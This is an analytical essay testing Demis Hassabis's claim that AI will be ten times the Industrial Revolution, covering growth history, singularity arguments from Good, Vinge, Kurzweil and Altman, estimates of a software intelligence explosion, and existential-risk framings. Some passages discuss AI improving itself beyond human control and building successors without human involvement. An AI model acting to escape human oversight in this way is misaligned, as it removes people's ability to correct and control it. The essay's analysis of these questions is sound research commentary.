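For much of human history, economic stagnation was the norm, as the Nobel committee noted when it awarded the 2025 economics prize for work on innovation and growth (Fortune, 2025). Steady growth began with the Industrial Revolution in the 18th century, but for a long time it was very slow.

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley re-examined the evidence for a takeoff in British incomes around 1800, which economists had once accepted, and found much less growth. Cotton and iron had expanded rapidly, but they were a small part of an economy in which most people still farmed, built, sewed or kept house for others. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues later reconstructed British output back to the 13th century and also found a gradual acceleration. The figures below are rounded, and those for Broadberry and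 colleagues are calculated from their income estimates at the start and end of each period.

| Period | Growth in British income per head, per year | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.2% | Crafts and Harley |
| 1800–1830 | 0.5% | Crafts and Harley |
| 1700–1750 | 0.2% | Broadberry and colleagues |
| 1750–1800 | 0.4% | Broadberry and colleagues |
| 1800–1850 | 0.7% | Broadberry and colleagues |

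Income takes about 350 years to double at 0.2% a year, and about 140 at 0.5%. On the newer estimates, the average Briton's income was about 75% higher in 1850 than in 1750. That is a large gain by the standards of earlier centuries, but a modern economy growing at 2% a year makes the same gain in under 30 years.

Health improved even later. Life expectancy at birth in England was about 40 in 1850, only slightly higher than a century before, partly because the growing industrial towns were unhealthy. It reached the high 40s by about 1900 and is now around 81. British income per head is now roughly fifteen times its 1750 level. Most of what people admire about the Industrial Revolution therefore happened after the period usually given that name.

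Over the very long run, though, nothing else in recorded history looks comparable to the Industrial Revolution. In 2017 Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, compiled rough historical data on life expectancy, income per head, extreme poverty, energy use, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. All of them change dramatically after industrialization. The fall of Rome, the Black Death, the rise of the great religions and the Scientific Revolution barely register by comparison. Muehlhauser acknowledged being an amateur historian, and the older figures involve a lot of guesswork. His measures also capture average living conditions rather than, say, people's beliefs, which a religion would affect most. Still, if the Industrial Revolution was the largest change on record by these measures, a change ten times as large is a remarkable prediction.

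### Ten times what?

Hassabis doesn't say what he is multiplying. Income is the easiest measure to use as an illustration, though the calculation here isn't his. Suppose the Industrial Revolution doubled income in a century, which slightly overstates Britain's growth between 1750 and 1850. For someone who starts with $10,000 a year, three readings of the forecast give very different results.

| What happens in a decade | Income at the end | Growth per year |
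|---|---|---|
| The same doubling | $20,000 | 7% |
| Ten times the gain | $110,000 | 27% |
| Ten doublings | $10.2 million | 100% |

The first row applies only the tenfold speed. In the second, the gain rises from $10,000 to $100,000. In the third, the economy goes through ten industrial revolutions in a row, each doubling income, so income ends up 1,024 times as high.

The first has a precedent in China, where income per head grew by 8 or 9% a year for about three decades after 1980, largely because the country adopted technology that richer countries already had. No large economy has sustained 27% growth for a decade. At 100%, output would grow each year by as much as it had in all of previous history, for ten years in a row.

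The "hundred X" from Stanford doesn't settle which reading Hassabis means. Ten times the effect in a tenth of the time is a hundred times the effect *per year*, so the hundred describes a rate rather than a total. If you count in dollars, the second row fits, because the original revolution added an average of $100 a year and this one adds $10,000. If you count in doublings, only the third row fits, because one doubling per century becomes one per year. The average person ends up well off by today's standards in the second row and a multimillionaire in the third.

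The comparison also depends on when the Industrial Revolution ended. If it includes everything since 1750, income has risen fifteenfold, and ten times that gain would make people about 140 times as rich. A tenth of the time would be about 27 years rather than ten, so income would grow by roughly 20% a year. Hassabis's "century" implies a shorter revolution, but at MIT he credited it with modern medicine and lower child mortality, most of which came well after 1850.

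Other measures can't grow tenfold. Life expectancy has risen by about 40 years since 1850, and ten times that would be another 400. Most people lived in extreme poverty two centuries ago and about one in ten do now, so AI could at most eliminate the rest. Of the things Muehlhauser measured, war-making capacity could easily grow tenfold, but that isn't what Hassabis means by a "new golden age".

His other comparisons don't narrow this down. In the July essay he likens AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire, but nobody has a growth rate for fire. In 2024 he seemed to rank both discoveries above the Industrial Revolution, while Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone rank electricity below it.

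The formula therefore supports only a minimum estimate. Even on the mildest reading, average income would double in about ten years, and growth that fast would be hard to miss in the statistics.

### Machines for muscle, machines for thought

Some people expect a change this large because AI is taking over work that needs thought, as industrial machines took over work that had needed the muscles of people and animals. Hassabis writes in his essay that "we've essentially found a way to make sand think", and in 2024 he said that human-level AI would make intelligence "an abundant tool" that could be used for almost anything.

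Invention depends more on thought than on muscle. A steam engine could pump water out of a coal mine, which made coal cheaper and steam engines cheaper to run, but people still had to design the next engine. AI can help design the next AI, and it already writes most of the code at the companies that make it. If that continues, the supply of inventive work could grow much faster than it did in the 19th century, when the only way to get more engineers was to raise and train them.

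The contrast between muscle and thought is a little too simple. The spinning machines that built Britain's cotton industry replaced dexterity at least as much as strength, and people at the time also saw machines take over skills that took years to learn.

AlphaFold is Hassabis's favorite evidence, and it is good evidence for part of the claim. Working out the structure of one protein in the laboratory used to take years, and fifty years of such work had produced about 150,000 structures. AlphaFold predicts a structure in seconds. DeepMind used it to predict about 200 million and released them for free. Hassabis said at Stanford that about three million researchers in 190 countries use AlphaFold.

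But AlphaFold learned from those 150,000 structures, so the sudden leap depended on half a century of slow laboratory work. Medicine has not become a thousand times faster either, because finding a protein's structure is an early step toward a drug and the later steps still take years. The same bottleneck limits Amodei's forecast. Hassabis told the Stanford students that there should be 20 AlphaFolds by now, and that his field has to stop talking about curing cancer hypothetically and actually do it. That was a fair description of the situation in May 2026, when AI had sped up some tasks enormously but there were few examples of this changing a whole industry.

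In the same talk, Hassabis complained that economists were "pretty skeptical" and kept asking where AI was showing up in GDP. "It's 10 times the Industrial Revolution," he said he wanted to tell them. "Can we start planning for that now?" Two months later, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, called for such planning in a statement described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). They warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution had, and in far less time.

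This is the best support the comparison has from outside the AI companies, though it is not entirely from outside. The signatories included the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic (Fortune, 2026), and one of the organizers, the economist Anton Korinek, was on leave at Anthropic. The statement is also much weaker than Hassabis's claim. It says that AI "may" become radically more powerful within ten years and that this "could" produce the larger transformation, and it gives no multiple. Someone who put the chance at 10% could have signed it, since even that chance is a good reason to prepare. Another organizer, Tom Cunningham of METR, compared the situation to driving in fog.

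### Coal, capital and a name that came later

The history of industrialization also gives reasons to doubt that technology alone sets the pace. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but around 1830 British industry still got about as much power from water wheels as from steam. Early engines burned a lot of coal and suited few jobs, and a mill owner with a good river had little reason to buy one. Engineers spent decades making them cheaper and more efficient.

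The spread of steam power also depended on conditions that inventors couldn't create. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that the famous machines were profitable first in Britain because labor there was expensive and coal was cheap, and that they would have lost money in a country where workers were cheap and fuel was expensive. Others put more weight on scientific culture, secure property or access to overseas markets. Historians still disagree about how much each factor mattered, but few think the engine alone would have been enough.

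Hassabis thinks AI has an equivalent of the Industrial Revolution's coal, at least for language. 虎嗅网 reports that at MIT he compared internet text to the oil that happened to be underground when physicists worked out the laws of electromagnetism. Without that fuel, he said, people in the 19th century would have had to develop nuclear or solar power from scratch. Two decades of online writing gave AI companies their fuel for free, and language turned out to be easier to learn than he had expected.

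The comparison is a good one, and it also suggests where data will be scarce. There is no twenty-year public record of every failed drug experiment. In the same conversation, Hassabis named scarce data and slow clinical trials as the obstacles to AI-designed medicines. AI may bring an industrial revolution to software, where data is plentiful, well before it does so in medicine or construction.

AI is getting capital much faster than steam did. In its early days DeepMind had a couple of million dollars, whereas companies now spend tens of billions training models. By Hassabis's account, though, AI lacks the suitable institutions that industrialization may have needed as well as coal. He told the Stanford audience that a regulation written two years earlier would already be "ancient history", and at MIT he said that nobody two or three decades ago had expected international bodies to become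 as weak as they are.

It is also hard to judge in advance whether something will compare to the Industrial Revolution, because people didn't know they were living through the original. French writers began to speak of an industrial revolution in the early 19th century, but the phrase only became common in English after Arnold Toynbee's lectures of the 1880s, more than a hundred years after Watt's patent. By then, historians could see which inventions had mattered. Hassabis is trying to make that judgment now when he predicts in his essay that people will one day see the present as "the foothills of the singularity". He may be right, but comparing a new technology to the most successful one on record leaves out all the technologies that disappointed.

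Weak GDP figures in the early years wouldn't refute Hassabis's comparison with the Industrial Revolution. An economist looking for the steam engine's effect on national income in 1790 would have found almost nothing, though something important was happening. But that quiet early phase lasted some forty or fifty years in Britain, so at ten times the speed it should last only four or five. Hassabis's forecast is about AGI, which he expects around 2030, give or take a year, and not the chatbots that came before it. If AGI arrives on his schedule and average incomes are still growing at 2% a year in 2036 or so, the comparison will be hard to defend.

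### What a tenfold speed-up would leave

What comforts people most about the analogy is that industrialization eventually turned out well. Fortune quotes a typical version, in which the children of displaced handloom weavers could work in the cotton mills or become trained engineers and telegraph operators.

Those jobs went to the weavers' children. Britain had about 240,000 handloom weavers around 1820 and about 40,000 by 1850. Over those thirty years, many weavers could grow old at the loom while their sons and daughters learned other work. At ten times the speed, the same collapse would take three years. A weaver who was 30 at the start would be 33 at the end, with decades of working life left, and a five-year-old child would be eight, still too young to be a telegraph operator.

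Korinek makes the same point about the economy in general, in a comment that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab published with the economists' statement. He argues that people had decades to get used to steam, electricity and computers, but may have only a few years to get used to AI. When Hassabis brought up the Industrial Revolution at MIT, the university's president, Sally Kornbluth, answered that people don't adapt any faster than they used to. Hassabis said there that speed was the most difficult challenge, and Zewe (2026) reports in *What does it mean to be a scientist* that the pace of development is behind Hassabis's biggest worries.

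He is optimistic because he thinks humans are "infinitely adaptable". He told The Guardian that our brains evolved for hunting and gathering, yet we live in modern civilization. That is true, but people have had about ten thousand years since the first farms to adjust, and many generations struggled, so it is poor evidence of what people can do in ten years. He did add the condition "if we're given the time", but a transition at ten times the speed would leave much less of it. He also expects today's students, the first to grow up with AI, to master it as his own generation mastered computers. That seems likely, but growing up takes about twenty years, twice as long as the transition he predicts.

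Parts of the analogy hold at any speed. AI could still make a scarce input cheap, spread into most industries and create kinds of work that nobody has thought of. The analogy fails for anything that relied on people retiring, children going to school or governments slowly learning what to regulate, because these processes don't become ten times faster along with the technology.

It is also much harder to believe both halves of Hassabis's prediction, though either could be right by itself. The Industrial Revolution was so big partly because it went on for so long. In its first century, British incomes rose by about three quarters and life expectancy hardly moved. The enormous gains came in the second century, once there were sewers, schools, railways and power grids. For Hassabis to be right about both size and speed, AI would have to change hospitals, homes and governments more thoroughly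 than industry did, in a tenth of the time.

Hassabis would have preferred a slower version. At Stanford he said that, if he had a magic wand, he would have built AGI in something like CERN, the international physics laboratory near Geneva, where the best scientists could check one another's work. AGI might have arrived ten years later, and in the meantime the world could have had more specialized systems like AlphaFold. He blames the pace on competition between companies and between countries. If he is right, people can still change the tenfold speed, because it isn't inherent in the technology as the tenfold size might be. The standards body he proposes in his essay could, if necessary, coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

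## The singularity, from a 1965 argument to a present-tense claim

Hassabis's phrase "the foothills of the singularity" uses a word that people have applied to technology since the 1950s, with several meanings. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite or stops having a value. In talk about history, it can mean that nobody can predict what comes next, that machines have started to improve themselves, or that technology keeps speeding up. Several heads of AI companies now say that the singularity is close or has already begun, and how believable that is depends largely on which meaning is used.

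### Good's last invention

The idea of self-improving machines goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing to break German codes. In an early version of the idea, Good (1962) began with a machine about as clever as a small lizard. He thought engineers could probably match a baby for many times the cost, and "the baby Newton" for slightly more. They could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

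In his better-known paper of 1965, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good left out the lizard and reduced the argument to a few steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every human, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
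4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people ever need to make.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Suppose the first machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs one that scores 150, which designs one that scores 175, and so on, with the gain halving each time. Every machine in the series designs a better one, but none reaches 200. Good needed a further premise about how quickly the gains shrink, and researchers are now trying to measure that rate. He also compared his machine with individual people, but building modern AI takes large teams, and a machine could be better than each engineer at a company without being better than all of them working together.

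In step 5, the machine is the last necessary invention only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often leave out this condition. For example, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* ends the sentence just before it. The same collection includes the paper's first line, in which Good says that human survival depends on building such a machine early, so he saw it as necessary as well as dangerous. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

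### Vinge's wall and Kurzweil's curve

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, did the most to attach the word "singularity" to this idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth", and so far larger than the Industrial Revolution. He based the comparison on speed. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by imagining the results of their actions. Machines that could do this even faster would leave us about as far behind as we have left other animals.

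Vinge wrote that beyond the singularity "our models must be discarded". He thought science fiction writers had noticed this first, because their most careful extrapolations now ran into "an opaque wall across the future".

Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, so his forecast has four years left. He also described what failure would look like, which few people who predict new eras do. In that case, computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would have some very powerful machines, but none would "wake up". Processor clock speeds did stall around 2005, but mostly because of heat, and chipmakers kept improving performance by running more calculations in parallel, which training AI requires.

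Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. The weak kind thinks as we do but faster, and the strong kind is better in some deeper way. He suggested that running a dog's mind at enormous speed might never produce a human insight. Much of the power of Amodei's "country of geniuses" comes from speed and numbers, so by Vinge's standard much of that power is of the weak kind.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil tied the singularity to a curve of accelerating technological change. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines it as a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that human life is irreversibly transformed. He expects no distinction between people and machines by the end of that period. He dates the singularity to 2045, according to *Technological singularity* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

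Kurzweil's central claim is that the rate of progress doubles every decade. He calculates that the 21st century will see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He gets this figure by counting each decade at the rate it ends with. If the rate rises smoothly, the total is closer to 15,000, but the difference hardly matters. The bigger problem is that nobody has a unit for progress in general. On his model, technology in 2026 should be advancing about six times as fast as in 2000, which may be true of computing but is certainly not true of house building.

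Kurzweil also says that we are near the "knee of the curve", where slow growth turns explosive, but an exponential curve has no knee. It grows by the same factor every year, and where it seems to bend depends on how you draw the graph. If you extend the graph by thirty years, the bend moves about thirty years later. Kurzweil concedes that growth rates will stay finite "from a strictly mathematical perspective", and that the changes will only appear to rupture history.

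### Three meanings

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each emphasize a different thing, although all three expect machines to become much smarter than people.

| Meaning | Main source | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A limit to prediction | Vinge | People keep forecasting successfully after machines surpass them |
| A self-improvement loop | Good | Each round of improvement takes longer than the last |
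| A curve that keeps steepening | Kurzweil | Progress settles at a constant speed |

Any of these can happen without the others. Kurzweil considers his curve regular enough to extend for a century, which is nearly the opposite of an opaque wall. A self-improvement loop could run inside a few companies while most technology advanced at its usual pace. The oldest known use of the word, by the mathematician John von Neumann in the 1950s, concerned accelerating technology and a point beyond which human affairs "could not continue". Vinge, who quotes it, thinks von Neumann still meant normal progress.

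The limit to prediction is the hardest of the three to define precisely. One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a set of replies to Vinge, pointed out that even if we are like ants beside such minds, we may still predict some of what they do. Vinge did not treat the limit as absolute either, since he went on to make forecasts about life after the singularity, including possible human extinction.

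### When a loop speeds up

To see how the self-improvement loop works, suppose AI does all the research on AI software, using a fixed number of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the next doubling takes more work. Progress speeds up only if the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research.

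In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) express this as *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1 and slows down when it is below 1.

The illustration below assumes that the first doubling takes six months and that twice as many researchers get twice as much done.

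| *r* | Work per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 0.9 times | about 3 years |
| 1 | 2 times | the same | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | over 500 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When *r* is 2, any number of doublings after those ten would fit into the following three weeks, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential. Good's argument needs *r* to be above 1, but his premises don't guarantee that.

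The underlying equation comes from the economist Charles Jones. If *A* is software efficiency and *F* is research input, then

growth of *A* per unit of time = *A*^(1 − β) × *F*^λ

Here β measures how much harder ideas get to find, and λ measures how much adding research at any one time helps. Once AI does the research, *F* rises in proportion to *A*, so the percentage growth rate varies with *A*^(λ − β). The growth rate rises over time only if λ is larger than β, which means that *r*, or λ divided by β, is greater than 1.

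Ho and Whitfill first measured research by counting published papers. Their central estimates of *r* were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out values below 1. Paper counts are also a poor measure of research. For example, language models rely on a technique that owes a lot to computer vision, so counting only language papers misses some of the work behind them.

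They then looked at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. By their figures, its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while language-model software became about three times as efficient each year. With two-thirds of the weight on computing, roughly its share of research spending, *r* is just below 1.

### How much chips hold it back

Even that figure is high, because AI systems doing research need chips to run experiments as well as to think. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if the supply of chips stays fixed, the effective value of *r* falls by a factor of three, which puts all their estimates below 1.

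Three months later, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho guessed that software was improving about tenfold a year, not the threefold assumed earlier. He credited Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson with pointing out that the old figure was too conservative. Using tenfold in the OpenAI calculation raises *r* to about 2, or 0.7 after the correction for chips. But Ho's 80% range for software progress runs from twofold to fiftyfold, which gives corrected values from 0.2 to 1.1. These estimates are some evidence against an explosion from software alone, but they are too uncertain to rule one out.

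Another reason Ho became more skeptical is that some of what looks like software progress may really come from using more chips. One set of experiments compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. At a small scale, the LSTM needed 6.3 times as much computing as the Transformer for the same result, and at thirty times that scale it needed 26 times as much. Extrapolated to the size of recent large models, the ratio exceeds 20,000. Ho calls this a heroic extrapolation, but if it is even roughly right, a few good ideas became far more valuable as companies bought more hardware. A million AI researchers couldn't produce such gains without more hardware. Ho still sees about a 15% chance of software improving a hundred-thousandfold in a year.

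Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines the limit using a standard economic formula in which chips and thinking can partly replace each other. Under one assumption about how easily they do so, an infinite supply of godlike AIs would speed up software progress only about 30 times. If chips and thinking carry equal weight, a somewhat more pessimistic assumption lowers the ceiling to 4, and a still more pessimistic one to 2. The ceiling therefore depends heavily on how easily chips and thinking can replace each other, which nobody has measured well. Even a ceiling of 30 would be strange to call a bottleneck in everyday terms, since it would allow two and a half years of progress in a month.

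The evidence on that quantity conflicts. According to a comment on *Estimating the substitutability between compute and cognitive labor*, one reading of how AI companies divide their budgets suggests that cognitive labor can replace computing power. A second reading, which accounts for the rising expense of experiments on the largest models, suggests that it can't. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected AI to help more with small experiments, where most of the work is writing the code. They disagreed about how often small experiments could substitute for large ones, because some algorithms work only at scale.

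Technological progress also depends on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they have to try things, see what happens and try again. Trammell concludes that an *r* below 1 rules out an explosion on fixed inputs, but that an *r* above 1 doesn't guarantee one, because the methods for dividing up and coordinating research also have to improve quickly. If they improve only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise forever. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion.

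All of these calculations hold the number of chips fixed, but companies plan to use more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, growing about fourfold a year. AI could therefore keep improving very quickly even with *r* below 1, but the pace would depend partly on construction and chip production.

### Can an event horizon be gentle?

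Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, combined all three meanings in *The Gentle Singularity*, a short essay from June 2025. "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started," he wrote, adding that the world was so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". He noted that people still died of disease and robots didn't walk the streets. He called the use of AI tools to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and expected other loops to follow, such as robots that build robots.

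Altman gives two reasons why all this should feel manageable. The first is that people get used to marvels quickly, so "wonders become routine, and then table stakes". The second is that exponential progress always looks vertical when we look ahead and flat when we look back, although it is one smooth curve.

The second reason has the same weakness as Kurzweil's knee. Any exponential, such as compound interest in a savings account, looks that way from every point on it, so the view isn't evidence that a takeoff has started. Smooth growth can also be fast. Altman himself imagines AI doing a decade of research in a month, and that could happen without any break in the curve.

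The event horizon is an apt image, though perhaps not in the way Altman intended. In physics, it is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return. Someone falling into a very large black hole would notice nothing on crossing it, because the forces that stretch a falling body are still weak there. But the traveler can no longer turn back, and those forces grow without limit on the way to the center, so feeling fine at the crossing is no evidence that the rest of the fall will be gentle.

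Taken literally, the image implies that nobody can stop or reverse the development of AI, which Altman asserts without arguing for it. Travelers past an event horizon can't choose where they end up, so the image also fits badly with the rest of his essay, where he asks society to start discussing what limits to place on AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, makes a similar objection without the physics. He argues that the world would become weird from having superintelligence, not from being close to it, and he calls the present the "calm before the storm". Altman's reassurance that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes doesn't impress him, because people did those things in 1000 BCE too, and the reassurance amounts to saying that people will be alive.

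Zvi also disputes the claim that people can adapt to almost anything. He argues that they can't adapt to competing with something that does every job better, just as they can't adapt to being decapitated. He compares the idea of humans merging with AI to chess, where teams of humans and computers briefly beat computers alone, until the humans no longer added anything. Altman's historical argument relies on people having found new work after the Industrial Revolution, but they found work that machines couldn't do, so Zvi's objection is a serious problem for it.

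Altman's plan for avoiding disaster is first to solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably acts on what people collectively want over the long term, and then to make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Zvi replies that Altman names the problem in the first step but offers no method for solving it. He also finds the two steps hard to reconcile, because an AI that follows humanity's collective wishes can't also give each user a great deal of freedom unless somebody decides when each takes priority.

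Altman's short-term forecasts have held up better than his metaphors. He expected 2026 to bring systems that "can figure out novel insights", and the Riemann proof alone is enough to make that forecast correct. His claim that scientists were already two or three times more productive is less secure, since it rests on what scientists say about themselves. The economist Robin Hanson asked why, in that case, their wages hadn't doubled or tripled. This objection doesn't refute the claim, because wages adjust slowly and don't track output exactly.

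### "We are in the Singularity"

In 2026, AI leaders began to describe the singularity as something already happening. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, had been saying since January that it was under way, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. In May, Hassabis said humanity was in the foothills of the singularity. In July, Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and added that he had been waiting for it his whole life. Musk then repeated that AI was "already superhuman at many things" and that "We are in the Singularity."

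Good's definition requires a machine to surpass people at *all* intellectual activities, so being superhuman at many of them falls well short. Even a calculator is superhuman at arithmetic. These men have not reached Vinge's opaque wall either, since they still make forecasts, such as Hassabis's date for AGI.

Hassabis was more careful than the other two about the self-improvement loop. He told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO*, that AI systems weren't yet getting better on their own. He described the current stage as "soft self-improvement", meaning that AI coding tools make engineers much more productive. The foothills metaphor suits that claim because the climb is still ahead and the climbers can decide how to make it. He also admitted choosing terms that were "a little bit provocative" because he wanted governments and economists to prepare. That motive is respectable, but it makes his wording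 weak evidence of how far along he thinks the process is.

Amodei prefers "the AI exponential", the most modest of these phrases, since an exponential has no horizon and no point of no return. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Growth with a shrinking doubling time is faster than exponential, so the phrase may be too modest. But the speedup doesn't prove that AI is improving itself, because companies were also spending far more on chips and staff.

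### What the laboratories measured

The best test of the present-tense claim is how much AI speeds up AI development. Public benchmarks can't measure this, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledged in June 2026, but they show how quickly models have gained the necessary skills. In one of them, CORE-Bench, a model must reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024, and fifteen months later their scores were near the test's ceiling. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the longest METR could measure.

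AI writes a very large share of the code inside the companies. The Next Web puts Claude's share at Anthropic at 80%, and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* puts it higher. The effect on research is less clear. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic research staff was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much. In August, the company reported that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

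Amdahl's law, which limits Amodei's medical forecast, helps explain how both could be true. If AI did its part of the work instantly and the total speed-up was still less than twofold, the rest must have taken more than half of the original time. The rest includes waiting for experiments, checking results and deciding what to try next.

An outside measure also suggests a real but partial gain. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports on the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would take very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later, though such days were still uncommon.

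People still make most of the larger decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool and found that people typically decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Axios adds that humans at the AI companies still choose research goals, validate results and oversee the computing infrastructure.

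Some of that judgment may be shifting as well. Anthropic took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web reports that Claude matched the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step within a project is easier than choosing the project, but research consists largely of such choices.

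In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimates at least a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without human involvement will exist by the end of 2028. Clark says he reached this view reluctantly, and Anthropic says it would like the world to have the option of slowing down, as Scientific American reports. Outsiders can't easily check the forecast. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that existing evidence may not be enough to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

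Ho and Whitfill suggest experiments that could narrow the uncertainty, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much less those with smaller budgets discover. Even full automation alone wouldn't resolve the uncertainty. In Anthropic's scenario of complete self-improvement, as The Decoder describes it, computing power alone limits the pace, the same limit that brings Ho and Whitfill's estimates of *r* below 1.

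## Technological adolescence and the most important period in history

Amodei opens *The Adolescence of Technology* with a scene from *Contact*, the film of Carl Sagan's novel. An astronomer has picked up a radio signal from an alien civilization, and a panel asks what single question she would put to them. She would ask how they survived their "technological adolescence" without destroying themselves. Amodei writes that he keeps returning to this scene because humanity is entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He says *Machines of Loving Grace* was about a civilization that had reached adulthood, and the new essay is about getting there. He ends by imagining the same story on thousands of worlds, where a species learns to use tools, survives industrialization and nuclear weapons, and then faces its "hardest and final challenge" when it builds machines that think.

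*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) quotes a similar story from Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). On many worlds, intelligent creatures discover science and soon gain the power to destroy themselves. Some "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and get safely through what Sagan called the time of perils, while others perish. Sagan's survivors live because they restrain themselves, but Amodei wrote in January that AI is such a "glittering prize" that civilization finds it very difficult to restrain it at all.

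### A cliff edge and a reckless teenager

In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity's power has grown faster than its wisdom. He compares the period since the first atomic test in 1945 to a walk along the edge of a cliff. Ord estimates the risk of existential catastrophe from natural causes, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, at about 1 in 10,000 per century. He puts the total risk from all causes over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and the risk from AI alone at 1 in 10. These figures are his own judgments, since nobody could measure the risks directly.

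In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill compares humanity to an imprudent teenager. Teenagers can die through recklessness, but they can also make choices about education or values that shape the next sixty years of their lives. MacAskill thinks humanity could similarly die out or settle permanently on bad values. Ord's metaphor of a precipice conveys only the first danger, although he also counts a permanent worldwide tyranny as an existential catastrophe.

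In both pictures the danger is avoidable, since a walker can step back from a cliff and a teenager can stay off the roof. But everyone who grows up has to go through a rite of passage.

### What the image assumes

We know what adolescence looks like because billions of people have been through it, but we know of only one technological civilization. Sagan called his story "a familiar progression", but he had no second example, and the philosopher Derek Parfit thought it fairly likely that there are no other intelligent beings in the observable universe. Humanity's stage of life is also a guess, because it depends on how long our species will last. Our species is about 300,000 years old. If it lasts a million years, it is now the equivalent of 24 in an 80-year life. If it lasts the billion years or so that the Earth should stay habitable, it is the equivalent of nine days old.

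The image also implies that growing older brings maturity. A teenager's brain develops without effort, and there are usually adults around who have already been through adolescence. Societies have neither advantage. They sometimes learn from a scare, as the United States and the Soviet Union did after the Cuban missile crisis, when they set up a hotline and agreed to limit nuclear tests. But they can also unlearn such lessons, and in 2019 the United States and Russia abandoned a treaty that had banned a whole class of their missiles for three decades.

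The adolescence metaphor implies that the danger is temporary, because adolescence ends. If Ord's 1 in 6 risk applied to every century from now on, the chance of surviving ten centuries would be 16%, and the chance of surviving fifty would be about 1 in 9,000. MacAskill points out that if the risk stays high forever, we can't expect a long future, and we lose much of the reason for thinking that survival now is enormously valuable. So anyone who says that we live in a time of perils also has to explain why the perils will end. Parfit's explanation was that people would spread to other planets. That would help against asteroids, but much less against hostile AI, which could travel too. Amodei hopes that trustworthy AI will help people foresee and prevent later dangers, though he says there is no guarantee.

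Amodei also believes that humanity tends to find the strength and wisdom it needs "seemingly at the last minute". The reply *On the Adolescence of Technology* jokingly compares this strategy to relying on the luck of Inspector Clouseau or Buffy the Vampire Slayer. The serious problem is that any species able to look back on its record has survived so far, so its record will contain no extinctions whether it was wise or merely lucky.

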